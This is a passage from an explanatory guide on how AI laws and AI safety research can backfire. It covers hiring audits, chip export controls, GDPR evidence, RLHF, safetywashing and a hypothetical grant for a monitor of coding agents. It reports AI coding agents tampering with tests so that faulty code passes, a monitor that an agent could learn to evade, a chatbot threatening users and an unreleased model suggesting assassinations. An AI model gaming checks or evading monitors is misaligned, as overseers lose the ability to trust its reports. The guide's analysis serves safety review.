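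This is strong evidence that the law failed but only weak evidence that it backfired. Wright and colleagues say that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. To backfire, the law would have had to cause some harm, such as leading applicants or managers to trust a biased tool because it had passed an audit. That is possible, since some news outlets wrongly reported that the law made companies prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers stopped using the tools altogether. Applicants are better off only if the people who replaced the software are fairer, which is hard to know because employers do not have to audit their human recruiters.

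A compute licence would avoid some of these faults. Its threshold is a number, and a very large training run needs a data centre that is difficult to hide, whereas outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives to a score. The licence could still fail in the same way if developers chose their own tests and an understaffed agency checked only that the report had arrived. In reply, supporters can propose a public register of licences, inspectors who can act without waiting for a complaint, and a penalty for concealing a bad test result that exceeds what the developer would lose by revealing it.

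### Activity moving elsewhere

One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools widely but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. This is small-scale displacement, and it counts as compliance. If the tools were biased, the change helped only applicants for jobs in the city.

Displacement becomes a backfire when the activity moves somewhere more dangerous. A developer that needs a licence to train a model at home might train it in a country with no inspectors and weaker protection against theft, then sell it to customers at home. Legislators can close much of this gap by regulating the sale as well as the training. The EU's data protection law works in a similar way, applying to any company that handles the personal data of EU residents, wherever the company is based. A developer could still leave the market, but it would lose its customers there, so a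 threat to leave is more credible against a small jurisdiction than a large one.

American controls on chip exports are the hardest case to judge. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American models of the time on many tests. DeepSeek built it with chips that the American company Nvidia had designed to comply with an earlier version of the restrictions.

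Critics of the controls concluded that the policy had strengthened the industry it was meant to hold back, because Chinese engineers had learned to use scarce chips more efficiently and Chinese chipmakers had gained customers who would otherwise have bought American products. Supporters answered that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had named the ban on advanced chips as his company's main problem. They argued that Chinese developers would have been further ahead with unlimited supplies, and that R1 also showed how much a developer could do with chips that the first version of the controls had let through.

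Both readings fit the release of R1 because they disagree about what would have happened without the controls. A good Chinese model shows that the controls did not stop progress, but not that they sped it up. To show that the controls backfired, a critic would need evidence that Chinese companies adopted methods or chips they would otherwise have neglected, and that they gained more from these than they lost in computing power. The evidence became harder to interpret after December 2025, when President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China. A strong Chinese model in 2026 could be partly due to the chip shortage, to the looser controls or to neither.

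Before the licensing law takes effect, officials should record how much large-scale training takes place at home and abroad, so that they can at least see whether training moves afterwards. Whether a developer that stays would respond by racing its rivals is a separate question that depends on what those rivals do.

### Advantage to large firms

A fixed cost burdens a small company more than a large one. If a licence costs $5 million in tests, lawyers and delay, it adds 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run but 0.5% to a $1 billion one. The smaller developer may drop out, leaving customers with less choice and the larger developer with less competition.

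The best-known evidence on such effects concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The law restricts how companies use personal data and sets fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared as the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%.

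Janßen and colleagues argue that the missing apps included some that people would have wanted, because developers cannot predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to launch them, the researchers estimated that the law would reduce consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32% in the long run. This estimate leaves out the benefit of better privacy. Apps became less intrusive after the law, although they had already been moving in that direction.

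Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was probably the main cause. In December 2017, Google had announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and in 2018 it carried out the first large removal of apps in its store's ten-year history. The number of apps began to fall more than a month before the GDPR applied, and 116,654 disappeared in a single day. Apple's store, which was subject to the same law, had no comparable drop. Google had also improved its automatic review of new apps, which could partly explain why fewer were added.

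This is a serious objection to the headline figure of a third, and it also weakens the 32% estimate, which depends on the fall in new apps. But Apple charges developers $99 every year, while Google charges $25 once, so Apple's store probably held fewer neglected apps for any law to remove, which weakens the comparison with Apple. Google's clear-out also cannot explain what Janßen and colleagues found when they surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The GDPR very likely removed some apps and discouraged others, but nobody knows how many. Even the Oxford researchers accept that it may have made some apps unviable.

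Johnson and colleagues (2020) studied a different market, in which outside companies supply websites with advertising and analytics technology. After the GDPR, websites used fewer of these suppliers and were more likely to drop small ones, so the market became more concentrated. The drop in the number of suppliers used was temporary, so an evaluator who looked only at the first weeks would have overstated the harm, while one who looked only a year later might have missed it.

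Neither study gives a number that a reviewer can apply to an AI licence, because the GDPR covers everyone from hobbyists to the largest companies, while a threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt almost everyone except the richest developers. The typical lost app cost little to make, so a few thousand euros of legal advice could lead its developer to abandon it, but would not lead anyone to abandon a $1 billion model. A licence poses the greatest danger to a company just below the threshold that wants to grow, and to small businesses if the agency makes them prove that a model they have adapted is still safe. The GDPR evidence is more relevant to a rule covering every product that uses AI.

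The difficulty of seeing this harm does carry over, because a company that never starts can't complain to a minister. The reviewer can ask the sponsor to count new entrants from a date before the law is announced, since some developers will change their plans as soon as they hear of it. The count also needs a control group, as the argument over Google's clear-out shows.

### Concentration of power

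Some people who worry about AI would welcome fewer developers. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explained their reasoning in a November 2025 interview, excerpted in *Quotes*, a collection of extracts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Two leading developers can agree on precautions more easily than ten can, and an outside body can supervise a few companies more closely than many. If competition leads developers to take risks, a licence that only three companies can obtain might be safer because it keeps others out.

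Toner objects that if the plan works, a few people, perhaps a company's executives or a government, will control an extremely powerful technology. She thinks small groups with that much power have usually been bad for everyone else. An agency with the power to refuse licences on safety grounds could also refuse one to a company because it had offended the president.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said in October 2025 that he fears both AI systems taking over the world and "the wrong humans taking over the world". He thinks measures against one danger often make the other worse. He also thinks it can do harm to give a government a power it may never use. Whoever proposes the power does not know who will hold office when somebody uses it.

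Weighing the two dangers depends heavily on how likely each one is. Toner's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, noted that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Suppose a licence would cut that chance by a tenth but add one percentage point to the chance of an equally bad seizure of power. If the chance of losing control is 50%, the licence cuts it by five points, but if the chance is 0.1%, the licence cuts it by only a hundredth of a point. The reduction equals the added risk when the chance of losing control is 10%. People who agree about the licence's effects could therefore still vote differently because they start from different estimates.

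Both sides rely on the judgement of experienced people, with little measurement to support it. But the case for fewer, better supervised developers depends on somebody supervising them well, and a reviewer can check that. New York's experience with 32 hiring audits is not encouraging, although frontier AI would attract more money and attention than a city's hiring law. If supervision fails, AI development will be concentrated among fewer developers without the intended gain in safety.

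The wording of the law also strongly affects how easily a government can abuse its licensing power. A legislature can publish the grounds for refusing a licence, let applicants appeal to a court, and give the decision to officials whom a minister cannot dismiss at will. It can also make the agency's powers expire unless a later legislature renews them. None of these provisions prevents a determined government from abusing its licensing power, but each makes abuse slower and more visible. A proposal that leaves the grounds for refusal to the minister's discretion should worry even people who like the current minister, because later ministers would have the same discretion.

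### Political backlash

A rule can also do harm by provoking opposition, especially from the companies that bear its costs. If its opponents then win enough legislative seats to repeal it and ban similar rules, the public could end up with less protection than if nobody had proposed it.

Karnofsky thinks this risk is higher in AI than in fields such as global health. He says some people may give global health a low priority, but few work against it. In AI, "there's some coalition that's trying to do the exact opposite" of almost any proposal, as Alex Bores found when he ran for Congress.

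The campaign against Bores does not show that his law left AI less regulated than before. Companies with billions of dollars at stake would probably have organised anyway. To blame a law for a backlash, a critic has to show that it turned neutral people into opponents or gave existing opponents an argument that worked. The critic should also count reactions to blocking rules, since a legislature that blocks every modest rule may face demands for a much harsher one after a serious accident.

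Sponsors can reduce the risk by finding out which objections changes to the text would resolve. A university group that fears losing access to models may drop its opposition in return for a clear research exemption. Weakening the law to please a company that opposes any inspection gains nothing, because the company will oppose the law anyway.

### Predictions about a law that never took effect

People made predictions about nearly all of these routes when they debated California's SB 1047. The bill applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue over serious harm. Opponents said companies would leave California and developers would stop releasing models for anyone to download and modify. Supporters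 said the bill affected only a few rich companies, which had already promised to do much of what it required.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security by concentrating on the largest models, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This was a dark logic argument, in which he identified a mechanism and a group of people who would be hurt.

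None of these predictions has been tested. SB 1047 never became law, so we can't know whether it would have driven companies away or prevented accidents. Both camps can still cite their forecasts as if events had confirmed them, and a reviewer should give such forecasts no more weight than the reasoning behind them.

California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. If few companies leave the state because of it, that will be some evidence about the effects of disclosure rules, but very little about the effects of the heavier duties in SB 1047. People who made predictions about the earlier bill could still use them by stating what they expect from SB 53, with numbers and dates.

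### The costs of doing nothing

The completed table lists five ways the licence could do harm. That list alone is not enough reason to reject the licence, because any rule looks bad compared with a world in which nothing goes wrong.

Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, names this error after the "nirvana approach" to policy, which the economist Harold Demsetz criticised in 1969. People who reason this way notice that the real world falls short of an ideal and conclude that somebody should intervene, without asking whether the intervention would do any better. Zhang argues that some supporters of AI rules point out that companies care about profit and assume that officials will do better, though officials may know less and react more slowly. Others demand standards that no system could meet. His example is a 2023 Chinese regulation that forbids so many outputs that, he argues, providers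 will make their chatbots refuse harmless requests.

The same criticism applies to opponents. Showing that a licensing agency would miss a third of dangerous models does not show that the public would be safer without the agency, since none would then be caught. Zhang offers self-regulation as the realistic alternative, and says that it works best when users can see the improvement and want it. Self-regulation may work for a chatbot that gives wrong answers, but it is much less likely to work for a model that helps a criminal attack a hospital's computers, because the hospital is not the developer's customer and cannot switch to a competitor.

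The remedy is to write a second dark logic model for the decision to do nothing. Without a licence, developers would still choose their own tests, and large ones might still buy up small ones. Power might concentrate in a few companies anyway, with no official able to inspect them. Some harms will appear in both tables, and those are no reason to prefer either option. For example, if training is already moving abroad because electricity is cheaper there, only the extra runs that leave because of the licence should count against it.

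## Tracing how a safety research project could do harm

A dark logic model works for a research project as well as for a law, but the steps differ because nobody has to obey a research paper. The harm depends on who uses the method and for what. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) offers a checklist for governments and foundations that fund alignment work, which is technical work to make AI systems act as their developers intend. It describes four ways such work could increase the risk of large accidents or misuse. A project might advance AI capabilities more than safety (relative progress), or make people think a system is safer than it is (a false sense of security). It might make a system safe enough for its developer to release but still too dangerous for everyone else (the dangerous valley), or more obedient to someone who wants to do harm (the bad principal).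 Guest and colleagues favour alignment work and expect that funders can avoid or reduce most of these problems.

### Relative progress

Suppose a university team wants to detect when a language model is deceiving its users, so it studies how the model keeps track of earlier parts of a document. Engineers at an AI developer read the team's paper and use it to design a model that can handle longer documents. Guest and colleagues cite a similar real case. In 2023, Poli and others designed a model for longer texts and wrote that their work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability research, the study of how models work internally.

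A project can also speed up AI without teaching engineers anything. If it makes a model more reliable, the model sells better and its developer can spend more on training the next one. Staff can also use the improved model to write code and run experiments. Some safety grants may pay for ordinary capabilities research, most likely when a programme has a large budget and a vague definition of safety. Warning people about AI's dangers can contribute too, because it involves explaining how powerful AI could become.

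Guest and colleagues doubt that accidental discoveries matter much, since so many people are deliberately trying to build more capable systems. A small safety team is unlikely to find something that all of them would have missed for long. The effect on sales is harder to dismiss, because developers are quickest to adopt the safety methods that make them money.

For this reason Guest and colleagues advise public funders to choose projects that mainly reduce risk, and to leave developers to pay for work that mainly makes models more useful. Applicants should explain why their project would mainly reduce risk, and outside experts should try to prove them wrong. A team whose finding could serve both purposes might share it only with people who work on safeguards. Guest and colleagues think this will often be the wrong choice, because other scientists could not check the finding or build on it.

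### Reporting safety and capabilities together

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call an increase in general ability that comes with safety work a capabilities externality. To compare safety progress with gains in general ability, they propose that a research team measure and report both how much its method improves a safety score and how much it changes scores for general ability.

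Their main example is anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input or a system's behaviour is unlike anything seen before. Models that identify ordinary photographs more accurately are usually better at this. Suppose each extra percentage point of accuracy normally raises the anomaly detection score by 0.8 points. If a method raises accuracy from 75% to 80% and detection from 70% to 74%, detection has improved only as much as the higher accuracy would predict. If a method instead raises detection to 78% and leaves accuracy at 75%, it has improved safety relative to capability.

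Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire in which researchers describe one way their own work could hasten the dangers of AI. They filled it in for outlier exposure, a technique that trains a detector on many kinds of unusual data so that it recognises kinds it wasn't trained on. They wrote that the technique might one day help models choose the most informative training data, which would speed up progress, and that a totalitarian government could use anomaly detection to strengthen its hold on power. They judged that neither risk outweighed the benefits.

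They had written the outlier exposure paper with a colleague and co-written another of the papers they assessed, and both papers did well. A reviewer should therefore ask someone else to fill in the form. Answering the questions can still reveal facts that a paper's summary would leave out. For the other paper, which tested whether AI agents behave morally in text games, they disclosed that the team had modified a widely used software library to generate text faster, a small contribution to capabilities that was unrelated to morality.

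A project with no capabilities externality can still fail if nobody adopts its method. Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand inputs designed to fool it. It makes image models less accurate on normal inputs and takes considerably more computing power, so most companies that classify images don't use it. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat such drawbacks as evidence that a method needs the support of firm regulation. A funder who insists on methods with no commercial benefit may pay for work that nobody uses.

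The comparison also lacks a common unit. Eight points of anomaly detection and one point of accuracy are both differences in test scores, and nobody knows how much either changes the chance of a disaster.

### How far safety tests measured general ability

Hendrycks, Mazeika and others later checked, in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), whether popular safety tests measure anything distinct from general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, language, reasoning and mathematics, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. That combination captured about 71% of the variation and gave each model a single capabilities score.

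Next they ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation and −100% means the reverse order. They scored every safety test so that higher meant safer. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation under 40% as low. For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

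| Safety test | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Right answers about long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
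| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety tests they examined largely tracked general ability. A developer could improve its results on these tests by training a bigger model, and then advertise that model as safer. They call this safetywashing. On some of the other tests, more capable models did worse, because they flattered users more and knew more about weapons.

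The choice of score can produce the same illusion. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, also improves with accuracy. In the simplest case, it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the less accurate model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the other. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Calibration error, which does not reward accuracy, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

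These figures are old. The strongest models in the study included Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which newer models have long since surpassed, and the correlations can change. Ren and colleagues believe that some tests built from deliberately tricky examples once measured something distinct but came to measure general ability. A reviewer should ask applicants to recalculate the correlation with current models.

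A high correlation also does not make a property unimportant. A chatbot that gives fewer false answers about medicines is safer for patients, even if it improved only because its developer trained a bigger model. But the correlation suggests to a funder that the improvement will probably happen without a grant. A low correlation alone does not show that a test measures anything useful, since a test that produced random numbers would also have one.

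### The dispute over learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case in which critics accuse safety researchers of speeding up AI. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they preferred. Safety researchers promoted the method as a way to teach AI systems goals that nobody can write down precisely. Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray described an early version for OpenAI in 2017.

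Developers then used RLHF to make chatbots people would pay for. Guest and colleagues say that RLHF made OpenAI's GPT-4 more useful, which probably increased its revenue and left more money for training later models. A successful product can also draw in competitors. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and put far more effort into AI products.

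Hendrycks and Mazeika question whether training on users' preferences is safety research. Users want good summaries and working code, so they prefer smarter models, and training on their preferences rewards general ability. The two researchers would rather teach models about lasting human values such as friendship and knowledge. The high correlation for MT-Bench supports their objection, although they helped produce that figure.

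Christiano defended the research in a January 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Guest and colleagues cite him for the view that RLHF may be most useful as a building block for more sophisticated methods. For example, people who cannot judge a long computer program unaided might judge it well if another AI system pointed out its faults. To train a model on those judgements, researchers would need a working method for learning from feedback.

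Developers also use RLHF directly for safety, by training models to refuse harmful requests. But it reduces misuse only if they use it this way. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and then trained it to be harmless. A tester using the version trained only to be helpful pretended to be an extremist who wanted to slow AI progress, and the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. OpenAI never intended to release that version.

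To show that safety researchers sped up commercial AI, a critic has to estimate when companies would have adopted RLHF without them. Search engines, advertisers and translation services also learn from human feedback, so companies had other routes to the idea. The more profitable the method was, the sooner one of them would have developed it. So safety researchers are responsible at most for its early arrival, not for everything companies have earned from it since.

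The same reasoning limits the credit researchers can claim. Companies that adopted RLHF for profit would soon have also used it to make models refuse harmful requests, if only to protect their reputations. The early start was worthwhile if researchers used the extra time to learn something about controlling more capable systems. Christiano and his critics disagree about how valuable that knowledge is, and neither side can observe what would have happened if RLHF had arrived two years later.

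### Safety concerns and the founding of AI companies

Guest and colleagues write that concern about large-scale AI risks contributed, to varying degrees, to the founding of three leading developers, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, a forum post, calls this the most infamous example of safety work accelerating AI. The claim about motives rests largely on press reports, and Guest and colleagues do not try to assess how much each company has since contributed to capabilities or to safety.

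People who fear AI may still decide to build it because they expect less careful people to build it otherwise. Whether that decision makes AI safer depends on what the company's founders, staff and investors would have done instead. If nobody had founded Anthropic, its researchers might have improved a competitor's models, argued for caution inside that competitor, or gone to universities, and each possibility gives a different answer. A careful developer might also publish safety methods that its rivals adopt, while its products push those rivals to release their own models sooner.

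The forum post gives about 60% confidence that AI safety work as a whole has done more good than harm, an estimate its writer would change easily. It also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who thinks people tend to overestimate how reliably good their actions are and that the true odds are worse than 51 to 49. Karnofsky works at Anthropic, so he has a reason to judge this history kindly, which gives his doubts more weight. But both figures are personal judgements, and a reviewer should not treat the founding of these companies as a precedent for or against a new project.

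### False security

A robot learning to grasp objects once placed its hand between the object and the camera, which made the people grading it think it was holding the object. Safety training can mislead people in the same way if it teaches a model to look safe without being safe. Training that works on today's models can also fail on more capable ones, after legislators have decided that the problem no longer needs a law.

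Guest and colleagues apply this argument to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also called Sydney, which threatened users in 2023. They believe Microsoft could have used RLHF to make the chatbot behave better, but that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't. The chatbot did little damage and made many people aware of the problem, whereas the fix might not have worked on later systems. This argument would be harder to make if someone had been badly hurt. A developer that wants to warn the public can publish what an early version did without selling that version.

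The remedies they recommend are more conventional. Outside auditors should examine risky systems, because a developer has an incentive to conclude that its own product is safe. Researchers should state whether they expect a method to keep working as models become more capable. Developers should also keep the ability to withdraw a model, for example by letting customers use it over the internet without giving them a copy.

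### Visible and hidden problems

Good research could still bring forward the release of a dangerous AI system. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise it, and illegible if it is obscure or falls into a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release a system, or allow its release, while they know of an unsolved problem, but they may well release one with problems they can't see. Solving the legible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to deal with the illegible ones.

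Suppose a developer refuses to sell an AI agent until it stops deleting customers' files. Its staff expect the fix to take two years. The agent also gives worse advice to people who trust it completely, but nobody at the company has noticed this, and outside researchers need 18 months to demonstrate it. If a safety team fixes the file deletion in six months instead, the agent goes on sale a year before anyone learns about the bad advice.

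Dai concludes that researchers do the most good by making hidden problems visible. Solving a visible problem leads developers to release AI systems sooner, while they may not use a solution to a hidden problem because they don't see the need for it.

The weakest premise is that known problems delay release. Developers sell chatbots even though they know users can get around the safeguards. If the developer in the example would have sold the agent anyway, fixing the file deletion saves customers' files without making the release any earlier. The argument also omits severity, and a fault that everyone can see might kill far more people than one that nobody has noticed. A sufficiently capable model might also do harm during training or testing, before its developer decides whether to release it.

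One reader of Dai's post complained that it contained no concrete examples. The lack of examples makes the argument hard to test, though someone could look for past cases in which a developer fixed a well-known fault, released the product early and then discovered another fault. Dai also acknowledges that the visibility of problems is a matter of degree.

In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a follow-up, Dai suggests persuading decision-makers that there are probably important problems they cannot see, so that they stop releasing systems just because they have no known faults. This is sensible but hard to apply, because no leader can show that no hidden problems remain. A developer could instead promise outsiders a fixed period, such as six months, to examine a system after its staff fix the last known fault.

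### The dangerous valley and the bad principal

A developer may release a dangerous system even when it fully understands the risk. Suppose an AI system for biology laboratories sometimes designs dangerous organisms by mistake, and its developer keeps it off the market because an accident would ruin the company. A safety project then makes such mistakes much rarer, and the developer starts selling the system. The company receives the profits, but other people would suffer most of the harm from an accident. The developer would not have sold the system if the project had achieved less, and the system might have been safe to sell if the project had achieved more. This is risk compensation, in which someone takes more risk because an activity has become safer.

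Guest and colleagues suggest licences that let a regulator block a release, and agreements under which developers would share extremely large profits and so gain less from taking risks. They also want better protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that a reckless group cannot release it. They accept that limiting who can build powerful systems may concentrate power. A research team cannot introduce a licence, but before giving a developer its method, it can ask what level of risk the developer would accept and who outside the company would check.

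The bad principal problem arises when the people an AI system obeys want to do harm. A dictatorship may hesitate to use AI to watch its citizens if the system often ignores instructions. A project that makes AI systems more obedient would remove that obstacle. By contrast, making GPT-4 follow OpenAI's intentions more closely should help it refuse a customer who asks for a weapon, because OpenAI does not want the customer to have one.

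The two remedies are to keep malicious groups from training their own powerful systems and from getting the weights of other people's. Guest and colleagues think protecting the weights matters more. They cite a 2023 experiment in which people who had a language model's weights removed most of its safety training for only hundreds of dollars. Neither remedy does much to stop a rich government that can train its own models, so a reviewer should ask whether an obedience method would help such a government more than it helps everyone else.

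The checklist covers backfires but not side harms. *A brief list* adds that methods for controlling AI could harm future AI systems, if those systems have interests that matter morally, or could create a hostile relationship between AI systems and people. Nobody can yet measure the first harm, but a reviewer can record it as a possibility.

### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety work in general may make AI more dangerous. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she doesn't get it, she will fall soon and break a few bones. If she does, she will climb higher and may die. Their argument that AI safety measures resemble chalk has four premises:

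1. AI will at some point fail disastrously, which they define as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people take safety measures than if they don't.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is very hard to believe. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

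Optimists deny the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people who write the code or enforce the rules. Near-perfect safety also requires far more precision than doing damage does. AI could help improve the safeguards, but if its power to protect and its power to harm were closely matched, harm would sometimes prevail by chance, and even one such period could be disastrous.

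These are good reasons to doubt that safeguards will work perfectly forever, but they do not make disaster certain, and the argument depends heavily on how likely disaster is. Expected harm is the probability of a disaster multiplied by how bad it would be. Suppose a disaster is certain without a safety measure and does 100 units of harm, while any disaster that happens with the measure does 130. If the measure gives a 40% chance of avoiding disaster, expected harm falls to 0.6 × 130 = 78. If it gives only a 10% chance, expected harm rises to 117. The measure is worth taking if the chance is above about 23%.

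Other people deny the second premise because they think safeguards can limit the damage when AI fails. For example, engineers could keep AI systems away from the controls of a power grid. A third group thinks that AI might do enough good before it fails to outweigh the harm, or that people might learn more from a serious failure than from a minor one. Cappelen and colleagues believe that these replies also face serious difficulties.

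The argument for withholding safeguards assumes that an early, minor AI disaster would persuade developers to stop. If it did not, they would carry on towards more powerful systems with fewer safeguards. The third premise is also false for some measures. A rule that forbids training more powerful models until outsiders have tested the existing ones holds back the growth in power. Cappelen and colleagues themselves exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which does not obviously make the instruments more dangerous over time. A reviewer can therefore ask whether a project would let a developer build or sell a more powerful system than it otherwise would, and whether the project would limit the damage if that system failed.

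### An imagined project: a monitor for AI programmers

Three university researchers ask a foundation for $400,000 to build a monitor for AI agents that write software. The agents sometimes tamper with the tests that check their code, so that faulty code appears to work. The monitor would read an agent's internal activity and flag tampering. A developer has offered its own agent for the research and hopes to include the monitor in its product. In a small trial with 100 planted cases of tampering, the monitor caught 70 and an existing tool caught 40, with equally few false alarms.

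The reviewer starts with relative progress. The agent completes 52% of its tasks with or without the monitor, so the monitor has no visible effect on the agent's capabilities. But the developer also wants to train the agent on the monitor's flags, and in the trial this training raised the completion rate to 57%. Such training is ordinary product development, which the developer can pay for. It might also teach the agent to tamper in ways the monitor misses.

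False security is a bigger concern. Human engineers now review everything the agent writes and catch 80 of every 100 cases. The developer's product manager would like to replace them with the monitor, which would let 30 of every 100 cases through instead of 20, even when working exactly as described. If the engineers stay, and their misses are unrelated to the monitor's, only about 6 would get through (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). The dangerous valley is a real possibility because the developer would save money by dismissing the engineers, while its customers would suffer from the faulty code.

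The bad principal problem is minor, because a monitor that detects only tampered tests is of little use to a dictator. Dai's argument matters more here, because the developer has not yet offered the agent to hospitals only on account of customers' complaints about tampering. With the monitor, the developer could start selling to hospitals before anyone has checked how else the agent might fail there. One commenter on *A brief list* also warned that security tools with extensive access have often introduced new weaknesses. The monitor would see every customer's code, so a criminal who broke into it would see the code too.

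If the foundation refuses the grant, the developer's own staff will probably build a weaker monitor within a year, and they may not publish how much it misses. The engineers might then lose their jobs anyway.

The foundation decides to change the project. It will pay for the monitor but not for training the agent on the monitor's flags. The researchers must be free to publish how many cases the monitor misses, and they must also test it on a more capable agent. The monitor will run on a separate machine and can read code but not alter it. The developer must sign an agreement to keep human review until independent testers find that the monitor alone misses fewer than 10 cases in 100. The agreement must also require the developer to let outsiders test the agent for other faults before selling it to hospitals. If the developer won't sign, the foundation will stop the project.

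## Working out how competing developers would respond

A safety method or a new rule changes what developers stand to gain from releasing a model or getting ahead of a rival, so a reviewer has to predict how developers will respond. A dangerous valley can arise even in the simplest case, a single developer with no rivals.

### The dangerous valley in numbers

Suppose a developer would gain 10 units from releasing a model and lose 50 if the model caused a disaster. If the probability of disaster is p, the developer's expected gain is 10 − 50p, so it releases the model whenever p is below 20%. Society as a whole, including the developer, would also gain 10 from the release but would lose 1,000 in a disaster, so it benefits on average only when p is below 1%.

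| Disaster risk | Developer's expected result from release | Does it release? | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −2.5 | No | 0 |
| 15% | +2.5 | Yes | −140 |
| 0.5% | +9.75 | Yes | +5 |

Research that cuts the risk from 25% to 15% therefore leaves society 140 units worse off, while research that cuts it to 0.5% makes the release worthwhile.

A foundation rarely knows in advance how well a project will work. If the only possible results were a 15% and a 0.5% risk of disaster, it would need to be about 97% sure of getting 0.5% before the project had a positive expected value (5 × 0.97 ≈ 140 × 0.03). Hardly any research project is that certain, so the foundation should look for a way to stop the release at 15%, such as a licence or a law that makes the developer pay more of the damage. If the developer expected to lose 200 in a disaster instead of 50, it would release the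 model only if the risk were below 5%.

This depends on the developer holding the model back at 25%. If it expected to lose only 30 units in a disaster, it would release the model at 25% anyway, and society would lose 240. The same research would then save society 100. Before worrying about a dangerous valley, a reviewer should find out whether the developer would release the model without the research.

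Rivals make the valley wider. If the developer would lose 5 units in customers by holding the model back, releasing it is the better choice whenever 10 − 50p is greater than −5, which is when the risk p is below 30%.

### When rivals use up a safety gain

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe) analyses risk compensation between competing states. Each state decides whether to deploy a technology before anyone has learned how to minimise its risks, and all the states share those risks. If they are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer will achieve less than expected or even increase the danger.

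In a hypothetical example, two states can each use a slow system with a 2% chance of causing an accident or a fast one with a 20% chance. Both consider the fast system too dangerous and use the slow one. Researchers then halve the fast system's accident rate to 10%, and both states switch to it, which raises each state's risk from 2% to 10%. If the states had already been using the fast system, the same research would have halved their risk.

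For a technology that some people use and others avoid, total risk is roughly the amount of use multiplied by the danger of each use. Halving the danger increases total risk only if use more than doubles. If use rises by half, total risk still falls by a quarter. A reviewer who suspects risk compensation should therefore estimate how far use could grow.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But a very hostile state close behind the leader will cut corners to gamble for an advantage, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. A policy that keeps a hostile rival just behind could therefore be more dangerous than one that keeps it far behind.

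### Whether developers should know each other's abilities

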